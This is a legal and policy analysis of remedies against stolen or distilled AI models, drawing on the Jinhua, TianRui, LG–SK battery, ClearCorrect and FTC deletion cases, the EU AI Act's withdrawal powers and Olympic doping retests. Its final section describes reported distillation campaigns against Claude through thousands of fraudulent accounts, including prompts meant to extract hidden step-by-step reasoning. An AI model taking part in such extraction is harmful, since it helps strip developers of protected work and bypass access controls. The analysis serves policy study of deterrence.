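Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit is a state-owned company in south-eastern China that planned to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. The American firm Micron is one of very few companies that know how to make DRAM at a competitive cost. Jinhua hired United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, to develop the process for a new factory complex in Jinjiang. Bloomberg's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges* put the cost of the complex at $6 billion.

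In December 2017 Micron sued UMC and Jinhua in the United States. It alleged that engineers had taken its memory-chip secrets when they left its Taiwanese subsidiary for UMC, and that these secrets were going into Jinhua's manufacturing process. If Micron was right, the secrets would save Jinhua years of research.

The Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List at the end of October 2018, before any court had ruled on Micron's claims. According to a later quotation in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the department cited a significant risk that Jinhua would become involved in activities contrary to American national security interests. It argued that Jinhua's new production, probably using American technology, threatened the survival of American companies that supplied memory chips for military systems. Within days the Justice Department announced criminal charges against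 Jinhua, UMC and several individuals.

When Jinhua was added to the Entity List, its factory was preparing for production and depended on American machines for depositing, etching and inspecting the layers of a chip. These machines need spare parts and regular servicing by the manufacturers' engineers. The American suppliers withdrew their staff, UMC suspended its work for Jinhua, and the planned mass production stalled. UMC was facing criminal charges by then, so its withdrawal can't be attributed to the Entity List alone.

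The legal cases took much longer and ended differently for the two companies. In October 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to a trade-secret offence, agreed to pay a $60 million fine and promised to help prosecutors. Jinhua fought the charges. Micron and Jinhua settled their own dispute in December 2023 on undisclosed terms, agreeing to drop their claims against each other.

On 27 February 2024, Judge Maxine Chesney found Jinhua not guilty after a non-jury trial. She concluded that prosecutors had failed to prove that the company misappropriated Micron's data, according to Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*. Jinhua said that it had always operated within the law.

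UMC's guilty plea is good evidence that someone took Micron's secrets, but Jinhua's acquittal means prosecutors did not prove its part in the theft beyond reasonable doubt. An AI case could easily end the same way if a contractor trained a model with stolen code and the client denied knowing the code was stolen.

### Penalties before a verdict

Jinhua lost access to American equipment about 64 months before the judge ruled. If the invented Firm B, whose copied model saved it twelve months, had been restricted for that long between accusation and verdict, the restrictions would have lasted more than five times as long as its head start. If B had then won its case, it would have missed several generations of AI models because of an accusation that prosecutors could not prove. But if the government had waited for the verdict, B would have kept its whole head start, and penalizing the copied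 model by then would have been nearly pointless.

A criminal court and the committee decide different questions and require different amounts of evidence, so Jinhua could be not guilty and still meet the test for the list. The acquittal therefore doesn't show that the Commerce Department was wrong. For the same reason, an acquittal doesn't remove a company from the list.

This flexibility makes the Entity List quick to use but weaker as a deterrent against theft. Much of the department's case against Jinhua concerned its factory's effect on American suppliers. A Chinese company that had developed a competitive process honestly would have posed much the same threat to them. If companies expect to be listed for succeeding, whether or not they steal, the list gives them little reason to do their own research.

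The Jinhua listing also worked unusually well because it targeted a chip factory that had not started production, and such a factory needs years of help from a handful of equipment makers, several of them American. A company with stolen model weights and enough chips, however, can run the model the same day. Export controls could still make it harder for that company to serve more customers or train a successor, so they would probably hinder its next model more than its use of the stolen one.

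Early restrictions would be easier to defend if they had an end date and a clear way to challenge them. For example, a government could block new chip sales for a few months while investigators examined the accused company's training records, and extend the ban only if the evidence of copying held up. Jinhua waited more than five years for a court to examine the evidence against it, and winning did not give it a right to buy the machines.

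## Goods made with stolen trade secrets

The Entity List cuts a company off from its suppliers, whereas trade secret law can keep the company's finished products off the market once someone shows that it used a rival's secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors don't know it, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. Recipes, manufacturing processes and model weights that a developer keeps on guarded servers can all qualify.

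### How Section 337 works

In the United States, Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 lets the International Trade Commission, a federal agency, bar imports that involve unfair competition. Companies mostly use it to enforce patents. Sterne Kessler's *ITC Section 337 Year in Review* (2026) counts 39 cases begun in 2025 that involved utility patents and only two that involved trade secrets.

A company that complains of stolen secrets has to prove three things:

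- Somebody misappropriated its secrets, meaning that they wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used them.
- Somebody is importing goods made with those secrets, or selling them after import.
- The imports threaten to destroy or substantially injure an American industry. A patent owner doesn't have to prove this.

Schmidtlein, Gosma and Kim (2026), in *Why the International Trade Commission Might Be the Best Forum to Enforce*, describe the timetable for a Commission case. The Commission normally decides within 30 days whether to investigate. The two sides then exchange evidence and argue the case before an administrative law judge, who gives a first decision 12 or 13 months into the investigation. The commissioners often review that decision and finish by month 16 or 17. The president then has 60 days to veto the result on policy grounds. The losing side can appeal to the Federal Circuit, the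 appeals court for patent and trade cases.

If the complaint succeeds, the Commission can issue an exclusion order, which requires customs officers to stop the goods at the border. It can also order the company to stop selling imported stock already in the country, but it can't award damages. Schmidtlein and colleagues, litigators who recommend this route, stress that an exclusion order acts on the goods, so it works even if the manufacturer has no American office to sue.

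### Theft in China, wheels in America

Amsted Industries, an American maker of cast steel railway wheels, licensed a secret manufacturing process to a Chinese foundry called Datong. In 2005 a Chinese competitor, TianRui, tried to get a licence too, but the companies could not agree on terms. TianRui then hired nine of Datong's employees, eight of whom had signed confidentiality agreements, and began making wheels for the American market.

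The Commission's judge found that TianRui had misappropriated 128 trade secrets. TianRui's expert admitted that its foundry used them and argued only that they weren't secret. Some of TianRui's specifications repeated typing errors from Datong's documents, which would be hard to explain if TianRui had written them independently.

TianRui appealed, arguing that the Commission could not judge conduct that took place in China. The Federal Circuit disagreed in *TianRui v. International Trade Commission* (2011). The majority said that the Commission was only setting conditions for entry to the American market, and that TianRui could still sell its wheels everywhere else. Had the court ruled for TianRui, a thief could have avoided Section 337 by making sure that the secrets changed hands abroad. One judge dissented, objecting that the misappropriation had happened entirely in a foreign country.

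Amsted had also stopped using the stolen process in its own American foundries. The court held that this didn't matter, because the imports could still hurt sales of the wheels Amsted made there by another method. An AI developer could presumably make the same argument if it had replaced the stolen model with a newer one.

### The battery case

In April 2019 the South Korean battery maker LG Chem complained to the Commission that SK Innovation, another South Korean company, had taken its trade secrets and used them to make batteries for electric cars.

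Earlier that month, an SK manager had searched the company's files for the name "LG" in English, Korean and Chinese. Team leaders received at least 75 spreadsheets listing documents to delete. One listed 980 documents, and SK later could not find 368 of them. The deletions continued after SK received the complaint, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Certain Lithium Ion Batteries, Battery Cells, Battery Modules, Battery Packs, Components Thereof* (2021). The commissioners found SK in default, which let them find a violation without a full trial of LG's claims.

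On 10 February 2021 the U.S. International Trade Commission (2021) announced a ten-year exclusion order against SK, with exceptions for SK's customers, who had done nothing wrong. SK could keep importing components for two years to make Volkswagen's batteries at its plant in Georgia, and for four years to make batteries for Ford's electric pickup truck. Ford had told the commissioners that a car maker has to choose a battery supplier about four years before launching a vehicle. Kia owners could still get replacement batteries.

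In April, just before the deadline for a presidential veto, SK agreed to pay LG 2 trillion won, or about $1.8 billion. The Commission permanently cancelled its orders in June (U.S. International Trade Commission, *Notice of Commission Decision to Institute a Rescission Proceeding*, 2021), ending the ten-year ban after about four months.

LG got a good result, and a payment of that size probably deters other companies too. But SK kept its place in the market because LG accepted money. By contrast, when an invader takes territory, the injured state can't release other states from their duty not to recognise the conquest. A government that wanted to deny stolen AI to a military rival would not want the victim to be able to accept money to let the rival keep it.

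### Limiting a ban to the head start

The two companies had disagreed most sharply about how long a ban should last. SK's expert estimated that SK would have needed at most one year to develop each secret independently. LG first asked for thirty years and later reduced its request to ten. The Commission's staff lawyers wanted at least five years but fewer than ten.

The U.S. International Trade Commission chose a ten-year import ban. It faulted SK's expert for estimating how long SK would take to rediscover the secrets one at a time, working from a list of what to look for, and for leaving out seven of the 22. The commissioners thought he should have estimated how long SK would have taken to develop the complete manufacturing process with its actual research staff. They were wary of SK's low estimate because the best evidence was probably in files that SK was presumed to have destroyed. SK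 could end the ban early by proving that it had redeveloped its batteries without LG's secrets.

Ordinary American courts often apply a similar limit. In *Winston Research v. 3M* (1965), a federal appeals court approved a two-year ban on a company that had used a competitor's secrets to build a precision tape recorder, roughly the time an honest competitor would have needed to develop one. The reasoning is that a shorter ban lets the wrongdoer keep some of its head start, while a permanent one deprives customers of a competitor that would eventually have entered the market.

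A ban's effect depends on its start date as well as its length. The Commission counted SK's ten-year ban from its order in 2021, although it thought SK had been benefiting from the secrets since 2017. If it had counted from 2017, only six years would have remained. Counting from the order makes sense because the wrongdoer has been using the secrets in the meantime, but the ban then starts only after the legal process is over.

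### The European directive

Directive 2016/943 requires every EU country to protect trade secrets through its own courts. Under Article 2, goods are infringing if their design, characteristics, functioning, production process or marketing "significantly benefits from trade secrets unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed". This covers goods that contain no trace of the secret, such as a chemical sold with the help of a stolen customer list. Judges must decide case by case how large a benefit is significant.

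Making, selling, importing, exporting or storing infringing goods is unlawful if the person doing it knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that somebody had used the secret unlawfully. A shop that buys such goods in good faith does nothing wrong at first. But if the secret's owner sends the shop credible evidence of the unlawful use, the shop can't plead ignorance about later sales.

The court can then prohibit sales, order a recall or have the goods destroyed. It must consider the infringer's conduct and the interests of third parties and the public. If it sets an end date for a ban on use or sale, Article 13 requires the ban to last long enough to remove "any commercial or economic advantage" the infringer could have gained. This resembles the American head-start limit, but that wording could arguably cover customers won as well as time saved.

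Under the directive, someone who neither knew nor should have known about the theft when they first used the secret can also ask to pay compensation instead of facing a ban. The court may agree if a ban would cause them disproportionate harm and money would reasonably satisfy the owner. The payment can't exceed what a licence would have cost for the period the ban would have covered.

### Can a customs officer stop a model?

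In the Federal Circuit's *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. ITC* (2015), the product arrived over the internet rather than through a port, as railway wheels and batteries must. ClearCorrect made plastic aligners for straightening teeth. It scanned models of patients' teeth in the United States and sent the scans to an affiliated company in Pakistan, which designed a series of digital tooth positions and sent them back electronically. ClearCorrect then 3D-printed these as physical models and moulded the aligners over them.

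The Commission found that the digital models infringed a competitor's patents and ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing them. The appeals court overturned the order. Section 337 covers the importation of "articles", and the majority held that the word means "material things". It relied on dictionaries from the period when Congress wrote the law, and on the law's remedies, since customs officers can seize physical goods at a port of entry but not electronic transmissions. The majority distinguished data sent electronically from data on a physical medium such as a compact disc or thumb drive.

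Garg and Fues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence at the Border*, quote Judge Newman's dissent, which complained that the ruling would lock the Commission into "technological antiquity". They also point out that in 2024 courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. The Commission is therefore unlikely to regain authority over digital imports unless Congress changes the law or the courts reconsider.

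Under *ClearCorrect*, Section 337 can't stop someone in Ohio from downloading stolen weights from a foreign server. It applies even less to a remote service, because the weights stay abroad and only answers cross the border. The Commission could exclude a hard drive containing the weights, but almost nobody needs to ship one.

By contrast, a foreign robot or phone with a stolen model installed is an article, and so is an AI chip made with stolen designs. *TianRui* might also cover goods that don't contain the model. If a manufacturer used stolen weights to design a battery, the weights would be part of the secret process behind it, much as Amsted's method was part of the process behind the wheels. The owner would still have to show that the model had contributed enough to justify a ban.

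Garg and Fues suggest another possibility for imported devices whose owners add the AI software later. In a case about fingerprint scanners, the Federal Circuit let the Commission act against a manufacturer that had helped its American customer add patent-infringing software after import. But that argument comes from patent law, and it would still apply only where a device is imported.

Courts elsewhere can read "article" more broadly. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London accepted that an article could be intangible under British copyright law. Getty still lost its claim that downloading an image model amounted to importing infringing copies of its photographs, because the judge found that the model's weights did not store the photographs. In a weight theft, the weights would be the stolen property, so that finding would not protect the thief.

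EU law is less clear about whether a downloaded model counts as infringing "goods". The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2021 that software supplied by download could count as goods, but it was interpreting a different directive, on commercial agents. The owner of stolen weights may not need to win this point, because the trade secrets directive separately prohibits using or disclosing the secret, which covers running or publishing the weights.

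American federal courts can also forbid the use of stolen secrets and award damages, even if no goods are imported. In 2024 a federal appeals court let Motorola recover for worldwide sales of radios that the Chinese company Hytera had built with Motorola's secrets, because Hytera had marketed the radios at American trade shows. But a court needs authority over the defendant, and Schmidtlein and colleagues warn that a judgment may be impractical to enforce against a company with no presence in the United States.

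### Is unauthorised distillation misappropriation?

All of this applies only if somebody took a trade secret. In distillation, the developer of the student model gets only the teacher model's answers, and lawyers disagree about whether those answers contain a trade secret.

Like Tiwari, Maldonado argues in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* that the answers a provider sells are not trade secrets. She adds that a company would struggle to prove that the answers taken had produced the rival model's skills.

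The best reply is that some providers hide a model's full step-by-step reasoning and give customers only a summary. A distiller who tricks the model into revealing the reasoning has obtained something the provider took steps to conceal. The *Compulife* ruling on scraped insurance quotes also gives some support to IAPS's idea that a large body of answers could be a trade secret.

Under the federal trade secret statute, reverse engineering (studying a product to learn how it works) is not an improper way to obtain a secret. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, in which courts let companies reverse-engineer games consoles. The comparison is fair, but both were copyright cases, and neither company had used a false identity to get a console.

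The same statute lists misrepresentation among the improper means. The official commentary on the model law that most states have adopted also says that a reverse engineer must acquire the product fairly and honestly, for example by buying it on the open market. A company that opens thousands of accounts under false names would probably fail that test. But lying to get something that isn't secret is not trade secret misappropriation, so the provider would still have to identify a secret.

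Most leading developers' terms of service forbid customers from training competing models on their models' outputs. In the United States, breaking such a term may lead only to a contract claim. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California held that breaking a software licence did not by itself make reverse engineering an improper means of acquiring a trade secret.

The European directive gives contracts more weight. It allows people to study a product they lawfully possess only if they have no legally valid duty not to extract its secret. A European court might therefore find that a customer who broke an anti-distillation term acquired any secret unlawfully. In either system, the provider has to trace the queries to somebody who accepted the terms. Monash Lens notes that this is hard when the distiller spreads the queries over many accounts and intermediaries.

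**Access by fraud.** Maldonado goes slightly further than CNAS and thinks campaigns that use thousands of fraudulent accounts probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal computer-crime statute. A conviction would punish the people who set up the accounts but would not by itself keep the distilled model off the market.

Section 337 might fill part of that gap, since it prohibits "unfair acts" in importation generally and doesn't mention trade secrets. A provider could argue that distillation through fraudulent accounts is an unfair act even if the model's answers weren't secret. That would be a new use of the law, and *ClearCorrect* would still limit it to physical goods.

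In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that copyright requires a human author, which leaves a model's answers unprotected. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights in an answer to the customer, so OpenAI would have little to sue over. Monash Lens adds that copyright doesn't protect hard work as such or a "method of operation", and that learning to reason like another model looks more like adopting a method than copying a text.

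The best recent ruling for the providers is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025). Ross had trained a legal search tool partly on material derived from the editorial summaries in Westlaw, a competing service. A federal judge rejected Ross's fair use defence, largely because Ross was building a competitor. But human editors had written those summaries, and Ross appealed.

None of these rulings decides whether distillation is misappropriation. The American authorities suggest it usually isn't when paying customers use an account in their own name and collect ordinary answers, even if they break the provider's terms. The provider's case is much stronger if the distiller used false identities to extract reasoning that the provider hid.

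### Firm A sues Firm B

Suppose Firm A is American, Firm B is based outside both the United States and the EU, and A can prove B copied its weights. As before, B publishes its improved version, but it also runs it as a paid service and puts it in robots.

| What B supplies | Section 337 | EU directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robots with the model installed | The Commission can exclude them | A court can ban them as infringing goods |
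| Weights to download | No imported article | Publishing them is unlawful, whether or not they count as goods |
| Answers from servers abroad | No imported article | Using the weights is unlawful, if a court has authority over B |

If A files its complaint on the day the robots go on sale in America, the Commission will probably decide about 17 months later. Any ban would therefore begin after B had sold robots for longer than the twelve months it saved by copying. The Commission could then exclude the robots for twelve months, or perhaps fourteen, since in the battery case it counted the time needed for the whole development process.

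B can escape much of this by training a clean replacement as soon as A complains. Without the stolen secrets, B would have needed fourteen months to reach its current standard, so it could finish the replacement before the Commission rules and keep selling robots with the new model. B would then have done the work it skipped by copying, but A would have received nothing for the sales it lost in the meantime and would have to seek damages from B in an ordinary court.

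In Europe, A could ask a national court for an interim ban, which might come much sooner if the evidence of copying was strong. A final ban would have to last long enough to remove B's advantage, so at least twelve months, and perhaps more if B had won customers it would keep afterwards.

If B had distilled A's model instead of copying the weights, A would first have to identify a trade secret in its model's answers. A would have its best chance if B had used false accounts to get at hidden reasoning. In Europe, A could also rely on its terms of service. Measuring the head start would also be harder, for the reasons CNAS gave.

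The start-up that built a medical product on B's published weights would not be liable at first, since it had no reason to suspect a theft. Once A had sent it convincing evidence, an EU court could treat further sales as unlawful, but could also let the start-up keep its product by paying a capped fee. This is close to the treatment the Namibia exception suggested for innocent users, but would do less harm to the start-up's business.

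The start-up might not have to pay even that if thousands of people had downloaded the weights, because it could argue that they were no longer secret. Under Article 13 of the directive, a ban on use or sale must end at the defendant's request if the secret has become public through no fault of the defendant. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court similarly refused to restrain a man who had reposted a program for unlocking DVDs after it had spread across the internet. B could not use the European exception, because it had published the weights itself.

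## Models ordered deleted or withdrawn

The owner of a stolen trade secret usually asks a court to stop a rival's sales. In several settlements, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and privacy law, has made companies destroy models because of how they had obtained or used the underlying data. European regulators can also withdraw a model from the market on safety grounds, but they have not yet done so.

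### The FTC's deletion orders

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos. The FTC alleged that between 2017 and 2019 the company extracted millions of images of faces from its users' photos and used them to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses. Everalbum had told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but it was already on for most of them.

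In earlier cases the FTC had fined companies and let them keep what they had built. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law journal's online digest, quotes FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra calling the Everalbum settlement an "important course correction". He contrasted it with cases in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion but both kept their algorithms. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) thought Everalbum was the first FTC settlement to require the deletion of technology developed with improperly obtained data. The agency had used similar wording in 2019 against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, but that company was already bankrupt.

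The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" using its users' biometric information. The words "in part" mattered because Everalbum had combined the Ever photos with public datasets, and the order made no exception for models trained partly on public data. The law firm Skadden (2021) asked whether a company in this position should be allowed to keep a model that does not itself contain the tainted data, which the Everalbum order did not allow.

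In 2022 the FTC used the same approach against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and Kurbo Inc over Kurbo, a weight-management app marketed for children as young as eight. The companies had collected children's information without proper parental consent. They paid $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Weight management companies Kurbo Inc and WW International Inc*, and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. An FTC announcement said they could keep the children's data if parents consented afterwards.

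The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system often flagged innocent customers. The complaint was mainly about how Rite Aid used the pictures of people's faces. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years. It also gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the pictures and any models derived from them.

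Rite Aid then had to find every third party, apart from government bodies, that had received the pictures or models. It had to send each one the FTC's complaint, tell it to delete the material and demand written confirmation. But the order did not directly oblige recipients with no other part in the matter to comply.

### How the FTC checked

The FTC relied mainly on the companies' own statements that they had deleted the models. Everalbum had to swear to the deletion under penalty of perjury and file a full compliance report a year later. For twenty years, the FTC could demand records within ten days, interview willing employees or pose as a customer. The order did not require an outside expert to look for surviving copies. The FTC also relied on a sworn statement for Rite Aid's deletion.

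The FTC agreed to publish Everalbum's compliance report after a campaign group asked it to, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. By then Everalbum had become Paravision. In the report, the company stated that it had filed its deletion statements on time and had not trained the technology it was selling on any Ever data. It also described that technology as among the highest ranked in the world in the US government's face recognition tests.

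If those claims are accurate, Everalbum lost its models and was still one of the leaders about a year later. The order allowed it to train a clean replacement, and its engineers already knew what had worked the first time. A company under a deletion order therefore loses roughly the time and money it needs to retrain. That may be a fairly small penalty for a face recognition model, but it would be a heavy one for a model that cost $300 million.

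The three cases are weak precedents for such a penalty because all three companies settled. No court had to decide whether the FTC could make an unwilling company destroy its most valuable asset. The Rite Aid method also needs a list of recipients, which Firm B would not have if it had published its stolen weights for anyone to download.

### The Anthropic settlement

The largest copyright settlement over AI training did not require the deletion or withdrawal of any model. Authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for downloading millions of pirated books. In June 2025 a federal judge held that training on books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that summer to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books. The court approved the deal in July 2026, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports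 that several people have appealed.

Under a class action settlement, Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. One author objected that the company should have to delete its models too. The judge replied that such requests went beyond the settlement (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

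There may have been no commercial model to delete. Anthropic said that no part of either pirate library was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. The judge repeated this statement without making a finding of her own. The statement doesn't cover models that Anthropic trained but never released.

The payment was a thousand times WW's penalty, so it may well discourage other companies from pirating books. But Anthropic could keep all its models. The authors were private claimants who could settle for money, as LG did in the battery case, whereas the FTC was enforcing a public rule and had less reason to accept a payment instead of deletion.

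### Withdrawing a model under safety laws

The EU's AI Act is the clearest existing law that lets a regulator remove a model whose developer evaded safety rules. It covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Act's *Article 93*, as reproduced by the European Commission, lets the Commission request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, or withdraw or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

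The Commission would normally reach this point in stages:

- It demands documents and information from the provider.
- If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model through an API or by examining the source code, and can appoint independent experts to help.
- It can open a structured dialogue, in which the provider may offer commitments.
- It can then request changes, or withdrawal or recall.

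These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. On 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests were about safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

Two weeks later, reporters asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. A spokesman replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*) but had not publicly withdrawn or recalled any model.

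Withdrawing a model for safety does not necessarily take away what the developer gained by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer skips a mandatory evaluation that would have delayed its launch by three months. The Commission finds out four months after launch and has the model withdrawn for two months while the evaluation takes place. Six months after launch, the developer has sold the model for four months, compared with three if it had obeyed the rule. To cancel the extra selling time, the Commission would have to keep the model off the market for three months, even if the evaluation finished sooner and found nothing wrong. The developer might still keep customers it had won by launching first.

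The Commission probably could not extend a withdrawal for that reason alone, since the power is designed to secure compliance and reduce risk. The power also applies only within the EU. A developer could keep using the model in its own research or selling it outside the EU.

American state laws are weaker. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that, for example, breaks its own published safety framework or fails to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

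Neither law creates a specific power to withdraw or delete a model. The first draft of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have let a court order the deletion of a dangerous model and its weights, but the governor vetoed the bill. A state attorney general might still seek an injunction under general laws against illegal business practices. Without an injunction, a company that spent $300 million on a model would risk a fine of about $1 million for a first violation.

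### Punishing athletes years later

A regulator may not discover a theft or a skipped test until the model is obsolete. Sports regulators have faced the same problem, since athletes can take drugs that laboratories cannot yet detect.

At the Olympic Games, officials divide each athlete's urine between two sealed bottles. The laboratory tests the first and uses the second to confirm a positive result. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) then stores samples so that laboratories can retest them with better methods. The World Anti-Doping Code allows ten years from the date of an offence to bring a case.

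Jamaica won the men's sprint relay in Beijing in 2008. Nesta Carter, who ran the first leg, tested negative at the time. In 2016 a laboratory retested his sample and found a banned stimulant, and the IOC disqualified the whole team in January 2017. Trinidad and Tobago moved up to gold. Retests of samples from the 2012 London Games revealed 73 rule violations and led to athletes losing 31 medals, largely because laboratories had learned to detect traces that some steroids leave in the body for weeks.

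Reassigning a medal corrects the record, but it can't give the Trinidadian runners the sponsorship they might have earned as Olympic champions in 2008. Similarly, late proof of theft wouldn't give an AI developer back the customers it lost to the thief. With that proof, courts could still order the thief to repay revenue, and governments could exclude it from contracts. The possibility of late proof would also worry a company considering theft now, because the company would have to defeat tests not yet invented.

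### A stored sample for a model

The closest equivalent of a urine sample is a sealed copy of the weights, taken on the day the developer releases the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. A provider may change the model behind its API many times a year, so it would have to store each version. Anyone can take a sample of an open-weight model by downloading it.

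Guarding the samples would be harder, because a central store of every company's weights would be a very attractive target for thieves. Developers could instead keep their own sealed copies and give the regulator a cryptographic hash of each one. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one weight would produce a different string. An investigator could therefore check years later that the developer had handed over the original file.

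A developer could still delete the file, leaving only the hash, which nobody can test for signs of copying. A rule would need to treat a missing file as evidence against the developer, much as the US trade commissioners held SK in default after it destroyed documents. The regulator could also keep the model's answers to a fixed set of questions. These would reveal less than the weights but would survive if the developer destroyed the file.

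The doping scandal at the 2014 Winter Games in Sochi shows why the developer should not have sole control. Russian officials found a way to open supposedly tamper-proof bottles and swapped athletes' urine for clean samples. The IOC disqualified dozens of Russian athletes, but the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 of them because the evidence against each was insufficient.

A model sample would also prove less than a urine sample, which can contain the banned drug itself. The weights might show that one model descends from another, but not whether the developer had permission or whether it skipped a safety test. Investigators would need dated training records for that.

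### How far the taint should run

The IOC disqualified Usain Bolt's relay result along with Carter's, although Bolt had done nothing wrong. It let him keep his medals for the individual races. A penalty against an AI model has no such natural limit, because other developers can build on the model indefinitely.

Suppose Firm B fine-tunes its stolen copy of Firm A's model. Firm C distils B's version into a model of its own, a software company builds a tutoring product on C's model, and a school buys the product.

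B made its model by fine-tuning the weights it stole from A, so the case for deleting it is strong. Deletion would also destroy B's own two months of work, but B chose to mix that work with stolen property. If the rule covered only the files B originally took, B could avoid deletion by altering them slightly.

C's distilled model contains none of A's weights but gets some of its skill from them. The FTC's orders differ on whether that would be enough for an order to cover it. The Everalbum wording covers models developed "using" the improper data, which C never handled. The Rite Aid wording covers anything "derived in whole or in part" from the data, which could more easily include a model trained on another model's answers.

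Taken literally, "in part" would cover too many models. People post AI-generated text online, and developers collect it to train new models. If B's customers posted its answers, many later developers would have used a little of the stolen model without knowing it.

Setting a minimum share of the training data would not solve this. Suppose B's model wrote 100 million of the ten trillion words C trained on, or 0.001%. Those words might have made no difference, or they might have given C its most valuable skill, since fine-tuning can work with very few examples.

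Exempting every distilled model would also be a mistake, because B could distil its stolen copy into a new model, delete the copy and keep most of the benefit.

American criminal law is more flexible. Courts generally exclude evidence that police found through an illegal search, known as the fruit of the poisonous tree, but they may admit it if its link to the illegal act has become weak enough. They consider how much time passed, what happened in between and how flagrant the misconduct was. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), the Supreme Court also allowed evidence about a murder victim's body, which police had found through improper questioning, because a search party would have found the body anyway.

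A similar rule for AI could depend on whether C knew where B's model came from, how much C deliberately took from it, and how long C would have needed to reach the same level without it. If C would have needed six months, a restriction on its model could end after six months.

The tutoring company may be able to switch to another model without rebuilding its whole product, though it would have to test the replacement. It could reasonably get notice and some months to switch, as Ford and Volkswagen got time to find other batteries. The school cannot investigate where the models in the software it buys came from, and punishing it would do little to deter B.

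The possible stopping points would have these results:

| Rule | Firm B's copy | Firm C's model | Tutoring product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete only the files B took | B keeps its altered version | C keeps it | No change |
| Delete models that began as A's weights | B deletes it | C keeps it | No change |
| Delete anything derived "in part" | B deletes it | C deletes it | Must switch models |
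| Also delete distilled models whose makers knew | B deletes it | C deletes it only if it knew | Must switch if C's model goes |
| Restrict use for the time saved | B waits twelve months | C waits for the time it saved | Must switch or wait |

The fourth rule seems the most workable. It covers B's copy and any model B distils from it, while sparing developers who picked up stray answers from the internet. It would need to treat C as knowing if C ignored obvious warnings, because otherwise companies would avoid asking. Its main drawback is that an innocent C keeps some of the benefit of the theft.

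The case for deleting C's model too is weaker if B evaded a safety rule instead of stealing. C's model might be safe even though B skipped a test on its own model, and a regulator can check by testing C's model directly. Deleting C's model would make sense only if it failed, or if C had used B to get round the same rule.

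## The 2026 distillation accusations and their evidence

Rules on deleting or restricting a model only work if someone can show where the model came from. During 2026, American companies, and then American officials, accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. The accusers mostly published conclusions and counts without the underlying records, so outsiders could check very little.

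Suspicions of distillation predate the 2026 accusations. Just Security recounts that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek extract large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

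### What the companies reported

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and Google's security researchers published a report the same day. Yusuf Mahmood cites both in his written testimony to the committee. According to CNAS, OpenAI saw distillers change their methods in response to new protections. Google documented more than 100,000 prompts in a single campaign to extract a model's step-by-step reasoning, but did not say who was behind it.

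Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) followed on 23 February and gave much more detail. The company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, so the three companies had allegedly gained access through resellers.

DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 of the exchanges. It asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade other answers against a marking scheme. It also asked for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million exchanges and focused on coding, data analysis and using software tools. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

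MiniMax's campaign involved over 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and tool use. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model in the meantime, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

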